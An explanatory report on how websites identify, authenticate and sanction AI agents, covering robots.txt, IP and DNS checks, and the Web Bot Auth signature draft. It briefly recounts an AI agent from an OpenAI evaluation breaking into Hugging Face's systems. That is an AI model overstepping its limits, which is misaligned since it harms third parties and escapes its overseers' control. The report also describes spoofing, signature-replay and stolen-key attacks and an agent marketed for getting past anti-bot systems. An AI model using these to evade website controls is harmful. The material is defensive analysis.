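# Identifying and sanctioning AI agents on websites and online platforms

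## Who is behind an AI agent's visit to a website?

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to take actions on websites and other online services (platforms), with little or no step-by-step direction from a person. Agents search shops, fill in forms, post messages, log in to accounts and sometimes make payments. Platforms were designed for people using browsers and for fairly simple programs, such as search engine crawlers, which copy pages for an index. An agent fits neither description well, and a platform often cannot tell which agent has arrived or who is responsible for its actions.

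AI agents still make few purchases. Autonomous agents made less than 1% of transactions over Black Friday and Cyber Monday 2026, according to International Business Times' *AI Shopping Agents Took Black Friday by Storm* (2026). They also often fail at shopping tasks. In a trial by the card company Visa, 22 agents went on 15 shopping trips each, and only 57% of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion (Wahba, 2026, *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*). Companies are already in disputes over agents' access to websites. *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Amazon blocked Meta's new agent, citing security, privacy and transparency, after asking Meta to remove Amazon from the assistant entirely.

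### One purchase, step by step

Suppose a shopper asks an agent to buy an electric kettle for under $40. She types the request into an app from the agent provider, the company that supplies the agent. The provider's software adds its own instructions, such as which tools the agent has and when it must stop and ask, and sends the combined text to a language model.

Very often a different company runs that model. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents and found that nearly all relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. Only the frontier AI companies and some Chinese developers ran their own models. The model vendor is the company that trains the model or sells access to it.

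The model returns text that amounts to "open this shop's search page and look for kettles". The provider's software carries out the step in a browser, and the shop sends back a page. The software passes that page to the model, which returns the next step. A purchase can take dozens of these rounds.

What the shop learns depends a good deal on where the browser runs. Muse runs on a virtual machine (a simulated computer inside a data centre) in Meta's own cloud, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). A smaller provider would probably rent machines from a cloud company, which would then be the network host, the party that connects the browser to the internet. The browser can also run on the shopper's own computer. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* describes a choice between a browser inside the app and an extension for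 the user's existing copy of Chrome.

The shop receives an HTTP request, a short block of text that a browser sends to ask for a page or submit a form. The first line identifies the requested page. The lines below it, called headers, carry details such as the preferred language, along with any cookies, which are bits of text that the site gave the browser earlier to recognise it later. The sender writes these headers and can put almost anything in them. One header is the user-agent string, in which a program names itself. The term "user agent" is older than AI agents. *Web User Agents* (2026), a draft note from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), a web standards body, defines a web user agent as any software that interacts with websites on behalf of its user. Chrome meets that definition, and a shopping agent appears to meet it too.

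For *ChatGPT agent's user-agent*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) told OpenAI's agent to open a page on his own site and logged every header. The user-agent string was the one Chrome normally sends from a Mac, but a second header gave the operating system as Linux. Willison at first took this for concealment, then noticed a third header containing the address chatgpt.com, along with a cryptographic signature. Although Willison had sent the agent, his name appeared nowhere in the log.

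The shop also receives an IP address, the number to which it must send its reply. A false address is much less useful to a sender than a false header, because the reply then goes to another machine. Public registers show which company holds which block of addresses, so the address of a cloud browser leads to a data centre, but not to the shopper and usually not to the model vendor. If the browser runs on the shopper's laptop, the address is normally that of her home connection, and the visit looks much like one she made herself. In both cases, a relay between the browser and the shop can replace the original address with its own.

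The shop has little else to go on until someone logs in. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the user describes the outcome, approves access to the website when asked, signs in through a secure form, and reviews requests for confirmation. OpenAI added the sign-in form on 25 August 2026. The user types the password herself, and OpenAI says the model never sees it, but Notebookcheck pointed out that the logged-in session stays on a computer at OpenAI. The shop can now link the visit to the shopper's account, but the login alone does not reveal that software is using it.

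At checkout, the shop gets a delivery address and a card number. But Muse pays with a card generated for each transaction, according to PPC Land's *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp*, so a shop could not link two orders by card number alone.

The model vendor has a different record of the same purchase. It holds the text that went into the model, the text that came out, and the account that paid for each call, but it does not see what the browser then did at the shop. The shop sees those actions but not the vendor account behind them. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) calls this split between site and vendor the observability gap. Whoever runs the agent's software can see both sides, but may have the least reason to volunteer that information after something has gone wrong.

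### Four roles, sometimes one party

The user is the person the agent acts for. The operator is the person or organisation that sets up the agent, runs it and can stop it. A shopper who gives a task to a consumer app is normally both, although the company that hosts the app can also stop the agent.

Sources use "operator" differently, which causes confusion. For Chocron and colleagues, the operator is whoever builds and deploys the agent and holds the account with the model vendor. Cloudflare, a company that relays and filters traffic for websites, lists OpenAI as the operator in its directory entry *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent*, and labels the access "intermediary", meaning that end users can control the agent. In the terms above, OpenAI is the agent provider. For sanctions, it helps to reserve "operator" for the party that started the particular agent and can stop it.

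Three invented cases show how far the roles can spread or collapse.

Suppose a bank offers its customers a shopping assistant, which it configured with a software company's agent-building product. The software company buys model access from an AI laboratory. The customer is the user, the bank is the operator, the software company is the agent provider and the laboratory is the model vendor. Staufer and colleagues describe a similar arrangement in Breeze, a product of the business-software company HubSpot. HubSpot's business customers configure the agents, OpenAI supplies the models, and neither HubSpot nor the business customer fully controls or sees what the other contributes.

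When a hobbyist downloads a free, open-source agent and runs it on a computer at home to look for second-hand camera lenses, he is both its user and its operator. The agent provider is a group of volunteers who published the code and cannot switch off his copy. If he pays for a hosted model, the vendor has an account in his name, but if he runs a downloadable model on his own machine, no vendor sees what the agent does.

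A laboratory fills all four roles when it trains a model, builds the software around it and gives the resulting agent a test task on its own machines.

A 2026 incident suggests that the laboratory can be hard to trace, even though there is only one party to find. An agent from an OpenAI evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, and OpenAI separately noticed something odd in its evaluation. Chocron and colleagues recount that the source became clear only when the two investigations connected. Hugging Face had no standard way to work out from the attack traffic which vendor to call.

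### Identification, authentication, authorisation and attribution

Discussions of agent identity tend to confuse four concepts. Identification is an agent's statement of what it is or whom it belongs to, whether or not the statement is true. Authentication is checking that the claimed identity is genuine. Authorisation is permission to take a particular action. Attribution is finding out afterwards who was responsible for an action.

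Authentication usually relies on a public-key signature. The sender has a matching pair of very large numbers, called keys, and keeps one private while publishing the other. Software computes a signature from the private key and the message text. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the message. Computing a valid signature without the private key is impractical, and changing the signed text makes the check fail. OpenAI signs its cloud browser's requests this way, under a draft standard called Web Bot Auth. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* gives the web address of the public keys, so that a site can confirm that a request came from ChatGPT.

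The kettle shop can get each of these right and still fail at the next:

- A request arrives with a user-agent string that names a well-known shopping agent. That is identification. The shop looks for a signature and finds none, so authentication fails. Anyone could have typed the name.
- Another request carries a valid signature, and the shop can be confident that it came from the provider's systems. The agent then tries to buy a $300 espresso machine for a customer who set a limit of $40. Authentication has succeeded and authorisation has not.
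- Two hundred signed requests arrive from two hundred customer accounts, each for one kettle and each within its limit. The next day the agents cancel every order, and the shop has turned away real buyers in the meantime. Every step had permission. The shop still cannot tell whether one person controls all the accounts, whether the provider's software has a fault, or whether hidden text on some other web page redirected the agents. Attribution fails.

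When an agent acts for someone, authentication involves two checks. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) separates the check on the agent software from the check on the human user and what that user agreed to delegate. The paper was written for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards. Many agents skip this separation and act as the user, through the user's session, so the platform's records show a customer and no agent. South instead recommends explicit delegation, in which the agent proves what it is allowed to do and remains distinguishable from the person it represents.

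Authorisation can also come from more than one party. A shopper can permit an agent to spend her money. Wahba reports that OpenAI's Wallet, introduced in November 2026, lets agents pay within limits the customer sets. But the shopper's permission does not determine whether the shop allows agents on its site, a distinction that matters in Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, the maker of the Comet browser agent.

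An AI agent's "identity" can also refer to several things. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) distinguishes the trained model, the agent as someone has configured it, the running process, and the authority that a person or organisation has delegated. The same configuration can run as thousands of processes at once, and a process that a platform bars may have ended within a minute anyway. Barring a whole model, if that were possible, would shut out every customer of every product built on it. Otsuka and colleagues also stress that a credential can verify what an agent is but cannot guarantee what it will do, since the same model can give different outputs to the same input. Platforms therefore need a way to respond to bad behaviour even if authentication is perfect.

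### Sanctions, and whom they act on

A sanction is a penalty or loss of access that someone imposes because an agent misbehaved. It reaches a party when that party bears the penalty or loss and cannot easily escape it. If a shop blocks the hobbyist's home IP address but he can get a new one by restarting his router, the sanction has not reached him.

The table gives only the party on which each sanction acts directly. Whether it reaches that party, or anyone else, is a separate matter.

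| Sanction | Who imposes it | Party it acts on directly |
|---|---|---|
| Address block | The platform, or a company that filters traffic for it | Whoever sends traffic from that address: often the agent provider for a cloud browser, the user's household for a browser at home |
| Account ban | The platform | The account holder, usually the user |
| Loss of model access | The model vendor | The holder of the vendor account: the agent provider for many consumer products, the operator for a self-run agent |
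| Lawsuit | A court, at the request of the platform or another injured party | The defendant, which in Amazon's case is an agent provider |
| Regulatory action | A public authority | Whichever person or company the law in question covers |

The last two rows are the least settled. Otsuka and colleagues surveyed the rules in April 2026 and found that no jurisdiction had established a liability framework for autonomous agents, so courts and regulators have to apply laws written for other purposes.

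The burden of a sanction can also fall on someone other than its intended target. Amazon's block is aimed at Meta, but it also stops shoppers who pay Meta $20 or $100 a month for Muse from using it on Amazon. An account ban can punish a customer for something the provider's software did without her knowledge. In the laboratory's case, the third row hardly makes sense because the model vendor would have to cut itself off.

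## What do user-agent names and published addresses prove?

Website owners checked the name in a visitor's user-agent string and the address it connected from long before AI agents existed, mainly to tell real search engine crawlers from impostors. Checking both can expose many false names, but it helps much less with an agent that gives no name.

### Different names for different jobs

A user-agent string is one line of text. The download tool curl can send just "curl/7.64.1", an example from MDN's *User Agent*, a reference page for web developers. Browsers send much longer strings that mention other browsers, because websites once sent different pages to different browsers and makers of new browsers copied the names that got better pages. Chrome's string still starts with "Mozilla/5.0" and ends with "Safari". A crawler usually adds its own name and a web address where site owners can read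 about it.

AI companies now use separate names for bots that do different jobs. A newspaper may want to appear in ChatGPT's search results without supplying training data, and it can only ask for that if the search and training crawlers have different names. The table gives the main names in the documentation of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, except that Google-Extended comes from Siteline's *Google-Agent*, a page in a bot directory, and OpenAI's entry in the last row is what Willison logged in 2025.

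| Job | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting training data | GPTBot | ClaudeBot | Google-Extended (a label for site owners' rules, not a separate crawler) |
| Building a search index | OAI-SearchBot | Claude-SearchBot | Googlebot |
| Fetching a page at a user's request | ChatGPT-User | Claude-User | Several, such as Google-NotebookLM |
| Operating a browser that the company hosts | Chrome's ordinary string, plus a signature | Claude-Agent | Google-Agent |

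The last row covers agents that can make purchases. Google added Google-Agent in March 2026 for agents that run on Google's infrastructure, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Adds Google-Agent User Agent* (2026). Claude-Agent likewise covers only browsers that Anthropic hosts. If a start-up builds a shopping agent on Claude and runs the browser itself, the shop's log may contain neither Anthropic's name nor its addresses.

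### robots.txt depends on the names

Site owners use these names in robots.txt, a text file at a standard place on a website that sets out which pages automated programs may visit. Calvano (2025), in *AI Bots and Robots.txt*, found the file on 94% of 12.9 million sites. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, defines the format in *RFC 9309*. Each group of rules begins with one or more user-agent names. The newspaper in the example above could write this:

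```
User-agent: OAI-SearchBot
Allow: /

User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
```

The slash stands for the whole site. A compliant crawler downloads the file, finds the group of rules under its own name and skips the pages they disallow.

Nothing on the server enforces the rules in robots.txt. Under the standard, crawlers are "requested to honor" the rules, which "are not a form of access authorization". *The case for the Robots Exclusion Protocol*, a paper for an IETF workshop, calls the arrangement an honor system. A crawler that never opens the file still gets the pages. So does one that switches to a name the owner has not listed, unless the file has a rule for all other crawlers and the crawler obeys it.

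OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all tell site owners that their main crawlers follow robots.txt, but their policies differ for fetches that a user requests. Anthropic lets a site block Claude-User with the file. OpenAI says the rules "may not apply" to ChatGPT-User, and PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes* reports that on 9 December 2025 OpenAI removed its wording about compliance. Google's user-triggered fetchers, including Google-Agent, generally ignore the file. A site that disallows all three companies' user-requested fetches should therefore expect only Anthropic to comply.

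OpenAI and Google give the same reason, that a person asked for the page. Chrome does not consult robots.txt when someone types in an address, and an agent that opens the same page for the same person is arguably in the same position. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) goes further, arguing that agents should have the access rights of the people they represent and that sites should limit the rate of visits instead of blocking agents. A shop owner would find this hard to act on, because she cannot confirm whether a person asked or how many pages the agent opened for that request.

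Of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues documented, 16 had no clear statement about robots.txt, CAPTCHAs or other methods of access, while six had statements that their crawlers respect robots.txt. The company behind one agent, Browser Use, advertised the agent's ability to get past anti-bot systems.

A newer signal lets site owners state a general "no AI training" preference instead of listing every training crawler. Anthropic began recognising it on 30 October 2026, and Search Engine World reports that OpenAI plans to follow. Compliance is again voluntary, and the signal does not apply to agents that visit a site to shop.

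### Checking the name against the address

A site can test a name by comparing it with the request's IP address, which is harder to fake.

The simpler check uses a list of addresses that the vendor publishes. Suppose a request to the kettle shop carries the name GPTBot:

1. The shop's software takes the name from the user-agent string and the IP address from the connection itself.
2. It downloads OpenAI's address list for GPTBot. OpenAI publishes a separate list for each of its named bots.
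3. It looks for the address in the listed ranges. A range written 192.0.2.0/24, for example, covers the 256 addresses from 192.0.2.0 to 192.0.2.255.
4. If no range contains the address, the software treats the name as false.

The check depends on the vendor's published list of addresses, and some vendors were slow to provide one. In early 2026, PPC Land's *Anthropic clarifies what its three web crawlers do* noted that site owners had no reliable way to confirm that a visitor was ClaudeBot. Anthropic's help page now links to a list. It also warns owners against blocking those addresses to opt out, because a blocked crawler cannot read robots.txt.

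The second check, forward-confirmed reverse DNS, needs no list. DNS translates names such as google.com into IP addresses, and a reverse lookup returns the name for an address. Whoever controls the address sets the reverse record, and whoever controls the domain name sets the forward one. Google tells site owners to do both lookups and check whether the results agree.

Suppose a forger rents a server at 203.0.113.7, sends Googlebot's user-agent string, and sets the server's reverse DNS record to a real Googlebot hostname. The genuine lookups are from Google's own example.

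| Step | Genuine Googlebot | Forger |
|---|---|---|
| Address in the shop's log | 66.249.66.1 | 203.0.113.7 |
| Reverse lookup of that address | crawl-66-249-66-1.googlebot.com | crawl-66-249-66-1.googlebot.com |
| Forward lookup of that name | 66.249.66.1 | 66.249.66.1 |
| Does it match the log? | Yes | No |

The reverse lookup alone would have fooled the shop. The forward lookup exposes the forgery because Google controls the googlebot.com records. A made-up hostname under googlebot.com would also fail, since the forward lookup would find no address for it. Google (2006) recommended the forward lookup for this reason.

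A match shows that the request came from an address the vendor vouches for. It does not identify the person who prompted the visit. It may not identify the company that made the request either, because some addresses on Google's lists serve Google Cloud customers, for instance when a customer's website fetches a news feed for one of its readers.

### Why the checks work poorly for agents

Once sites start to trust an agent's name, attackers have a reason to copy it. *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that an online marketplace received 414,210 visits under the name of a widely used consumer agent during one week in October 2026. Every visit went to the sign-in page and returned an error, because attackers were trying stolen usernames and passwords in bulk. The security company Cequence, which supplied the figures, counted only about two-thirds as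 many genuine agent visits across five industries that week. If the agent's provider published a list of its addresses, checking the visits against it would probably have exposed the false name. Without a list, the marketplace would have had nothing to compare the name with.

Agents also have a practical reason to look like browsers. Many operate a real copy of Chrome or of Chromium, the open-source browser on which Chrome is based. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), the current draft of Web Bot Auth, notes that such an agent may want to present itself as Chromium so that pages display properly, and gives this as one reason to put an agent's identity in a signature instead. But compatibility does not fully excuse a missing name, because an agent can identify itself and still mention the browser, as Google-Agent does in its desktop string. It is less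 certain that every site will then send the agent the right page.

An agent's user-agent string often depends on the default setting. Cloudflare rents out cloud browsers through its Browser Run service. According to its documentation, browsers that a customer controls directly send Chrome's usual string unless the customer changes it. A developer who never thinks about identification will therefore run an agent that looks like Chrome.

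Addresses have a different weakness when an agent provider rents its machines from a cloud company. The provider can publish the addresses it uses, but Meunier and Major note that little connects those addresses to the provider. Another customer may have the same address next month, or share it already. Buying a dedicated block of addresses would help, but they say this is expensive, slow and requires specialists, and a second-hand block may carry a bad reputation from its previous owner.

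A published address list is no use for identifying an agent that runs on the user's own computer. The provider cannot list the home connections of all its customers, and would expose them if it did. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* reported in 2025 that requests from Perplexity's Comet appeared to come from the user's home IP address and carried Chrome's user-agent string. Neither check works on such requests, because Chrome's string does not identify them as coming from a particular company's machines.

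### How many agents disclose themselves?

The 2025 AI Agent Index, by Staufer and colleagues, has the clearest count by product. For 21 of its 30 agents, the researchers found no documented practice of disclosing by default that the agent is an AI. The 30 were 12 chat applications, five browser agents and 13 business platforms, all publicly available by the end of 2025. The researchers chose them from 95 candidates for their autonomy and their public or commercial importance.

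That figure includes disclosure to an agent's users as well as to outsiders, so two narrower counts are better guides to what a website can detect. Seven agents had published stable user-agent strings and IP address ranges, which a site needs for the first check. Six explicitly used Chrome-like strings together with home or local IP addresses, and only ChatGPT agent signed its requests.

The researchers worked from public documents and demonstrations and did not test what the agents sent. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 provided substantive comments. Some agents may disclose more or less than their documentation suggests. The index also gives a little-used business tool the same weight as ChatGPT agent, so it does not measure the share of visits in which an agent gives its name.

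Arkose Labs found that 97.7% of the AI agent sessions it judged legitimate carried no verified identity disclosure (Lagonsin, 2026, *AI agents surge on protected transactions, Arkose says*). The data cover July to September 2026 and come from logins, registrations, checkouts and similar steps on the sites of Arkose's customers.

Arkose sells bot detection, so it benefits if businesses conclude they cannot rely on agents to identify themselves. It also decided which sessions were legitimate and published percentages without the underlying counts. *Most AI Agents Don't Say Who They Are* (Hinton, 2026) reports that Meta is an Arkose customer, and Arkose classes Meta's Muse as a good agent that does not identify itself.

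Hinton explains that the other 2.3% of sessions carried a valid Web Bot Auth signature. An agent that put its true name in the user-agent string but did not sign would therefore not count as "verified" and would fall within the 97.7%. The figure measures how rarely agents prove their identity at these steps, not the share that hide it. The true share of unsigned sessions is probably higher, because Arkose recognises agents by their behaviour and browser environment, and the agents it misses are unlikely to sign.

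The overall percentage also depends heavily on a few products. ChatGPT agent signed 78.4% of its sessions and was the only agent to sign at scale. If it signed legitimate sessions at the same rate, it made up at most about 3% of them (2.3 divided by 0.784). Muse, which appears to websites as Chrome, launched on 8 September, and its sessions grew more than 30-fold that month. If one large provider started signing its requests, the figure could change within a quarter.

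## How does Web Bot Auth work, and what does a valid signature show?

Web Bot Auth lets websites recognise automated visitors by a cryptographic signature, rather than by a name anyone can copy or an IP address that several companies may share. The sender signs each request with a private key and publishes the matching public key at a web address. A valid signature shows that someone who holds a key for that address signed the request, but not who that person or company is or whether the website should let the agent in.

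Web Bot Auth builds on HTTP Message Signatures (RFC 9421), a standard the IETF published in February 2024 that lets a sender sign chosen parts of any web request. Web Bot Auth adds rules about which parts an automated program must sign and where a website can find the program's key. The current text is a draft dated 1 September 2026 by Meunier and Major, who work at Cloudflare and Google.

### A signed request, line by line

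The draft's own example looks like this, with notes added after the arrows:

```
GET /path/to/resource HTTP/1.1
Host: origin.example.com
Signature-Agent: sig="https://signer.example.com"   <- where the keys are
Signature-Input: sig=("@authority"                  <- signed: the site's name
    "signature-agent";key="sig");                   <- signed: the header above
    created=1700000000;                             <- start time
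    expires=1700011111;                             <- end time
    keyid="ba3e64==";                               <- which key to use
    tag="web-bot-auth"                              <- which set of rules
Signature: sig=abc==                                <- the signature itself
```

The first two lines are an ordinary page request. The other three headers belong to Web Bot Auth. One request can carry several signatures, so the label "sig" shows that these headers belong to the same one.

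Signature-Agent gives the web address where the sender publishes its keys. Signature-Input lists what the signature covers. In this example, it covers the site's name (origin.example.com) and the Signature-Agent header, so nobody can swap in a different address without invalidating the signature. A sender must cover at least this much, but it may sign the page's full address instead of just the site's name.

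The two times are in seconds since the start of 1970. This signature lasts 11,111 seconds, a little over three hours, and Meunier and Major recommend a maximum of 24 hours. The key identifier is a fingerprint, a short code computed from the public key. The one in the example is shortened, and a real one has 43 characters. The tag shows that the signature is meant for Web Bot Auth rather than another use of RFC 9421.

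To produce the signature, the agent's software first writes out the covered parts as a short text, the signature base:

```
"@authority": origin.example.com
"signature-agent";key="sig": "https://signer.example.com"
"@signature-params": (everything after "sig=" in Signature-Input)
```

It then signs this text with the private key and puts the result in the last header, where the example has only a placeholder. The text does not include the page's path, /path/to/resource, so the signature would still be valid for a different page on the same site.

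### Checking the signature

Suppose this request arrives at the kettle shop:

1. The shop's software reads the three headers. If they are garbled, it can refuse the request.
2. It looks for a key with the right fingerprint among those it has already downloaded from signer.example.com.
3. If it has no such key, it downloads the key directory, a file at the fixed path `/.well-known/http-message-signatures-directory` on that site.
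4. It rebuilds the signature base from the request it received and checks the signature against the public key.
5. It checks that the signature has not expired.

The download uses an encrypted HTTPS connection, which confirms that the file comes from signer.example.com. The draft's sample directory contains one key, valid for 30 days, and lets anyone who downloads it keep their copy for one day, so most checks need no download.

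The download is also risky because a stranger chose the address. An attacker could give the address of a machine inside the shop's private network, or of a server that sends an endless file. Meunier and Major advise limiting the file size, the waiting time and the addresses the software may contact. A small shop would probably leave this to a company that filters its traffic.

The check has three possible outcomes:

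| Outcome | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | The signature and the key are both good | The agent signed the request a minute ago with a key in its directory |
| Invalid | The signature, the key, the covered parts or the times fail the check | Someone changed the Signature-Agent address after signing |
| Unverified | The shop cannot get enough information to decide | The key directory is offline and the shop has no copy |

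If a shop treated "unverified" as "invalid", it would turn away a legitimate agent whenever the agent's provider's directory went down, and the same outage could affect many other sites. Treating "unverified" as "verified" would admit anyone who named an unreachable address. Meunier and Major suggest using an "unverified" result as one signal among others.

### Why the address and the key go together

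Agent providers need to change their keys from time to time, so under the draft a shop identifies an agent by the web address where it found the key, not by the key itself. The provider adds a new key to the directory, starts using it and later removes the old one, while the shop's rules for that address continue to apply. If the shop has a key but cannot connect it to an address, it can recognise the agent only by the key's fingerprint, and only until the key changes.

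The fixed path matters too, because internet standards reserve it for whoever runs the domain. The draft also allows an agent to name a key file elsewhere on a website, such as on a page that belongs to one customer of a hosting company. In that case, a valid signature does not show that the website's owner approved the key.

The shop must look up the address and the key as a pair. An attacker could exploit a shop that searched by fingerprint alone:

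1. The attacker makes a key pair and publishes the public key at attacker.example.
2. The attacker sends the shop a correctly signed request that names attacker.example. The shop downloads the key and stores it.
3. The attacker signs a second request with the same key, but this time names chatgpt.com in the Signature-Agent header.
4. The shop finds the fingerprint among its stored keys. The signature matches, and the shop records a visit from ChatGPT.

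OpenAI could not notice this, because the shop never contacted its directory, and changing OpenAI's keys would not help. A shop that looks up the pair finds no such key for chatgpt.com, so it downloads OpenAI's directory. The key is not there either, so the shop refuses to attribute the request to OpenAI.

Anyone can also host someone else's public key at their own address, as Jonathan Hoyland pointed out at a November 2025 meeting, according to minutes from the IETF (2025). The copier cannot sign requests without the private key, but could try to register someone else's agent as their own. To prevent this, the directory's server can sign its response with the private key for every public key it lists, which a copier cannot do. The draft recommends these signatures, and Cloudflare's *Web Bot Auth* documentation tells bot owners to include them. In July, Singh (2026) reported in *Hosted Key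 Directories for Web Bot Auth* that no verifier he had observed enforced them.

### Reusing a copied signature

Anyone who gets hold of a signature can resend it until it expires. The possible harm depends on what the signature covers.

Suppose an agent asks the shop for its page of kettles and signs only the required minimum. An attacker who finds the headers in a poorly protected server log can attach them to a request to the shop's sign-in page, with any username and password, and the signature will still be valid. With the lifetime in the draft's example, the attacker has up to three hours to do this. The signature would fail at any other shop, because the site's name would be different. It also does not log the attacker in as the agent's customer. That normally takes a cookie, though a log that exposes the signature might well expose the cookie too.

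An agent can limit the damage by signing more of the request:

| What the signature covers | What an attacker can still change |
|---|---|
| The site's name | The page, the search terms, the type of request and any submitted data |
| The site's name, the type of request and the path of the page | The search terms and any submitted data |
| The type of request, the full address and a digest (fingerprint) of the submitted data | None of these, but he can repeat the same request |

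The ChatGPT agent request that Willison logged in 2025 belongs in the middle row, and its signature was valid for one hour. A copy of that signature would not work on another page. But if ChatGPT signed a login request the same way, an attacker could copy the request and change the username and password, because the signature did not cover submitted data. Meunier and Major do not require a digest of the submitted data, because the software would have to hold the whole submission in memory before sending it, and most automated requests submit nothing.

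To stop exact repeats, the sender can include a nonce, which is a single-use random value, and the site can refuse any nonce it has seen before. ChatGPT agent's signature included one. The draft leaves this check to each site, and Singh found no verifier that did it. His own software limits the risk by making signatures expire after 60 seconds, and Cloudflare tells bot owners that a minute is often enough. If the lifetime is very short, an honest request can fail because the sender's and site's clocks differ.

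### What a valid signature leaves open

Meunier and Major state that a valid signature does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign, or whether anyone authorised the request.

The signature on a ChatGPT visit identifies OpenAI, the agent provider, but not the shopper who gave the task, because every customer's visit carries the same identifier. After the two hundred cancelled kettle orders, for example, the shop could block chatgpt.com, which would also block every innocent ChatGPT customer, or it could look for evidence in its own account records.

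A valid signature links a request to a company only if the shop already knows whose domain the key is published on. Anyone, including a criminal, can buy a domain, publish a key there and sign requests that pass all the same checks as OpenAI's.

A signature cannot show authorisation either, because it contains no information about what the customer agreed to. Showing authorisation requires a delegation credential, a signed statement that a named party has authorised the agent to do certain things. Meunier and Major give the example of an agent that belongs to Alice and uses another company's remote browser. The agent and the browser both sign the request, and the browser's signature also covers the agent's. The signatures show the site that the browser forwarded a request carrying the agent's signature, but not that Alice's agent gave the browser permission to act.

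The IETF's *Web Bot Auth* charter deliberately excludes checking the end user's identity and tracking the reputation of particular bots.

The draft also lets an agent abandon its address and start again at another, which matters more for sanctions than the cryptography does. If many shops block chatgpt.com, OpenAI has a problem, because it wants its customers' agents to get in under a name that shops recognise. But an unknown operator loses very little by moving to a new domain. Meunier and Major accept this, since they designed the protocol for honest agents that want sites to recognise them.

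Under the draft, a site should not conclude from a missing signature that the visitor is automated, human or trying to hide. A shopper using Chrome at home sends no signature, and neither does Meta's Muse or a program that tries stolen passwords. The site can still decide how to treat visitors who send no signature.

#### Operators without a website of their own

The hobbyist whose agent searches for camera lenses may not have a website where they can publish a public key. Singh proposes that a hosting service publish key directories for many small operators, with each operator keeping its own private key. He runs such a service, Airlock Protocol, so he has a stake in the proposal.

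Shared hosting makes it harder to sanction one agent alone because, according to Singh, at least one widely used verification programme treats all the keys in a directory as a single agent. If one customer of the hosting service attacks a shop, a block could shut out the hobbyist and everyone else in the same directory. Singh's preferred solution is to give each customer a separate subdomain, which existing verifiers would already treat as a separate agent. Alternatively, sites could apply their rules to each combination of address and key, but they would need to keep much longer lists.

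### A stolen key

Someone who steals an agent provider's private key can sign any request to any site in the provider's name, and so can do far more than someone who copies a signature.

Suppose the provider discovers the theft at noon on Monday and removes the key from its directory at once. The draft defines no revocation, meaning that the provider has no channel for telling websites that a key is bad. Each site finds out only when it next downloads the directory. With the example's cache time of 86,400 seconds:

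- A shop that last downloaded the directory at 12:05 on Sunday drops the stolen key at 12:05 on Monday, five minutes after its removal.
- A shop that downloaded it at 11:59 on Monday can go on accepting the key until 11:59 on Tuesday.

If sites' downloads are spread evenly over the day, the average delay is about 12 hours.

The delay can be longer if the directory is unreachable when a shop's copy expires. The draft forbids shops from deleting the stored copy after a failed download, because otherwise an outage would cancel an honest provider's keys everywhere at once. But this rule could also let a thief use a stolen key for longer by knocking the directory offline.

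Meunier and Major describe short signature lifetimes as the only measure that works faster than removing the key. That is true for copied signatures, but short lifetimes do little against someone who has the key and can keep making new signatures.

A replacement key may help more. When the real agent arrives with a key the shop has never seen, the shop may download the directory again. The new copy replaces the old one and lacks the stolen key, so the shop no longer accepts the thief's signatures. This would probably protect a busy shop within minutes if its software makes the extra download. A shop the agent rarely visits could stay exposed for the full day. The method also works only if the new key was not already in the directory, but for routine changes the draft advises providers to publish the next key in advance.

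Providers can also choose a shorter cache time. Singh recommends caching shared directories for minutes, and his software uses 300 seconds, which would normally cut the worst delay from a day to five minutes. But sites then have to download the file much more often, and a short outage affects more of them.

### Agent cards and registries

A web address alone gives a shop owner little idea of what an agent does or whom to contact about it. Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier (2026), in *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth*, propose a separate file for this information, the signature agent card. It can contain:

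- the agent's name, a page about it and a contact address
- the user-agent string that it normally sends
- its name for robots.txt purposes, and which robots.txt rules it follows
- whether a user's request triggers its visits or it crawls on its own
- its purpose and how many requests a site should expect
- where to find its keys and its list of IP addresses.

The contact address would probably be the most useful part after an incident. In the attack on Hugging Face, a card could have supplied an email address at OpenAI, but only if the attacking agent had signed its requests. However, a card needs only one field, and no particular field is required. The sender also writes its own card, so an agent can declare that its visits respond to users' requests without giving the shop any more proof of this. A later version from June, the IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), takes most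 of its field names from OAuth, a widely used standard for giving one program access to an account on another service.

In this proposal, a registry is a plain list of web addresses that each lead to a card. Anyone can publish a registry, for example as a file on the code-sharing site GitHub. Its operator can notify websites when it adds or removes an agent, and websites should confirm a removal by downloading the list again. In urgent cases, this would be faster than waiting for the next routine download.

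Guerreiro and colleagues warn that malicious actors may list someone else's details, so a website must check any signature on a card. They do not specify who should be admitted to a registry or what should get an agent removed. Removal could become a serious sanction if many sites relied on the same registry, but the proposal includes no procedure for imposing or appealing it.

### Who signs and who checks

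OpenAI says that every request from ChatGPT Work's cloud browser carries the three headers and names chatgpt.com. Arkose found that some ChatGPT agent sessions were unsigned, but this does not necessarily contradict OpenAI's claim, since Arkose may have counted other ChatGPT products as well.

Google is at an earlier stage. On 4 May 2026, it added instructions for checking its signatures, according to its *Changelog* (2026). Google signs only some requests from Google-Agent, under the address agent.bot.goog, according to its *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)*. A shop that refused every unsigned visit from Google-Agent would therefore turn away genuine ones. Search Engine Journal reports that Google advises sites to keep checking names and IP addresses in the meantime.

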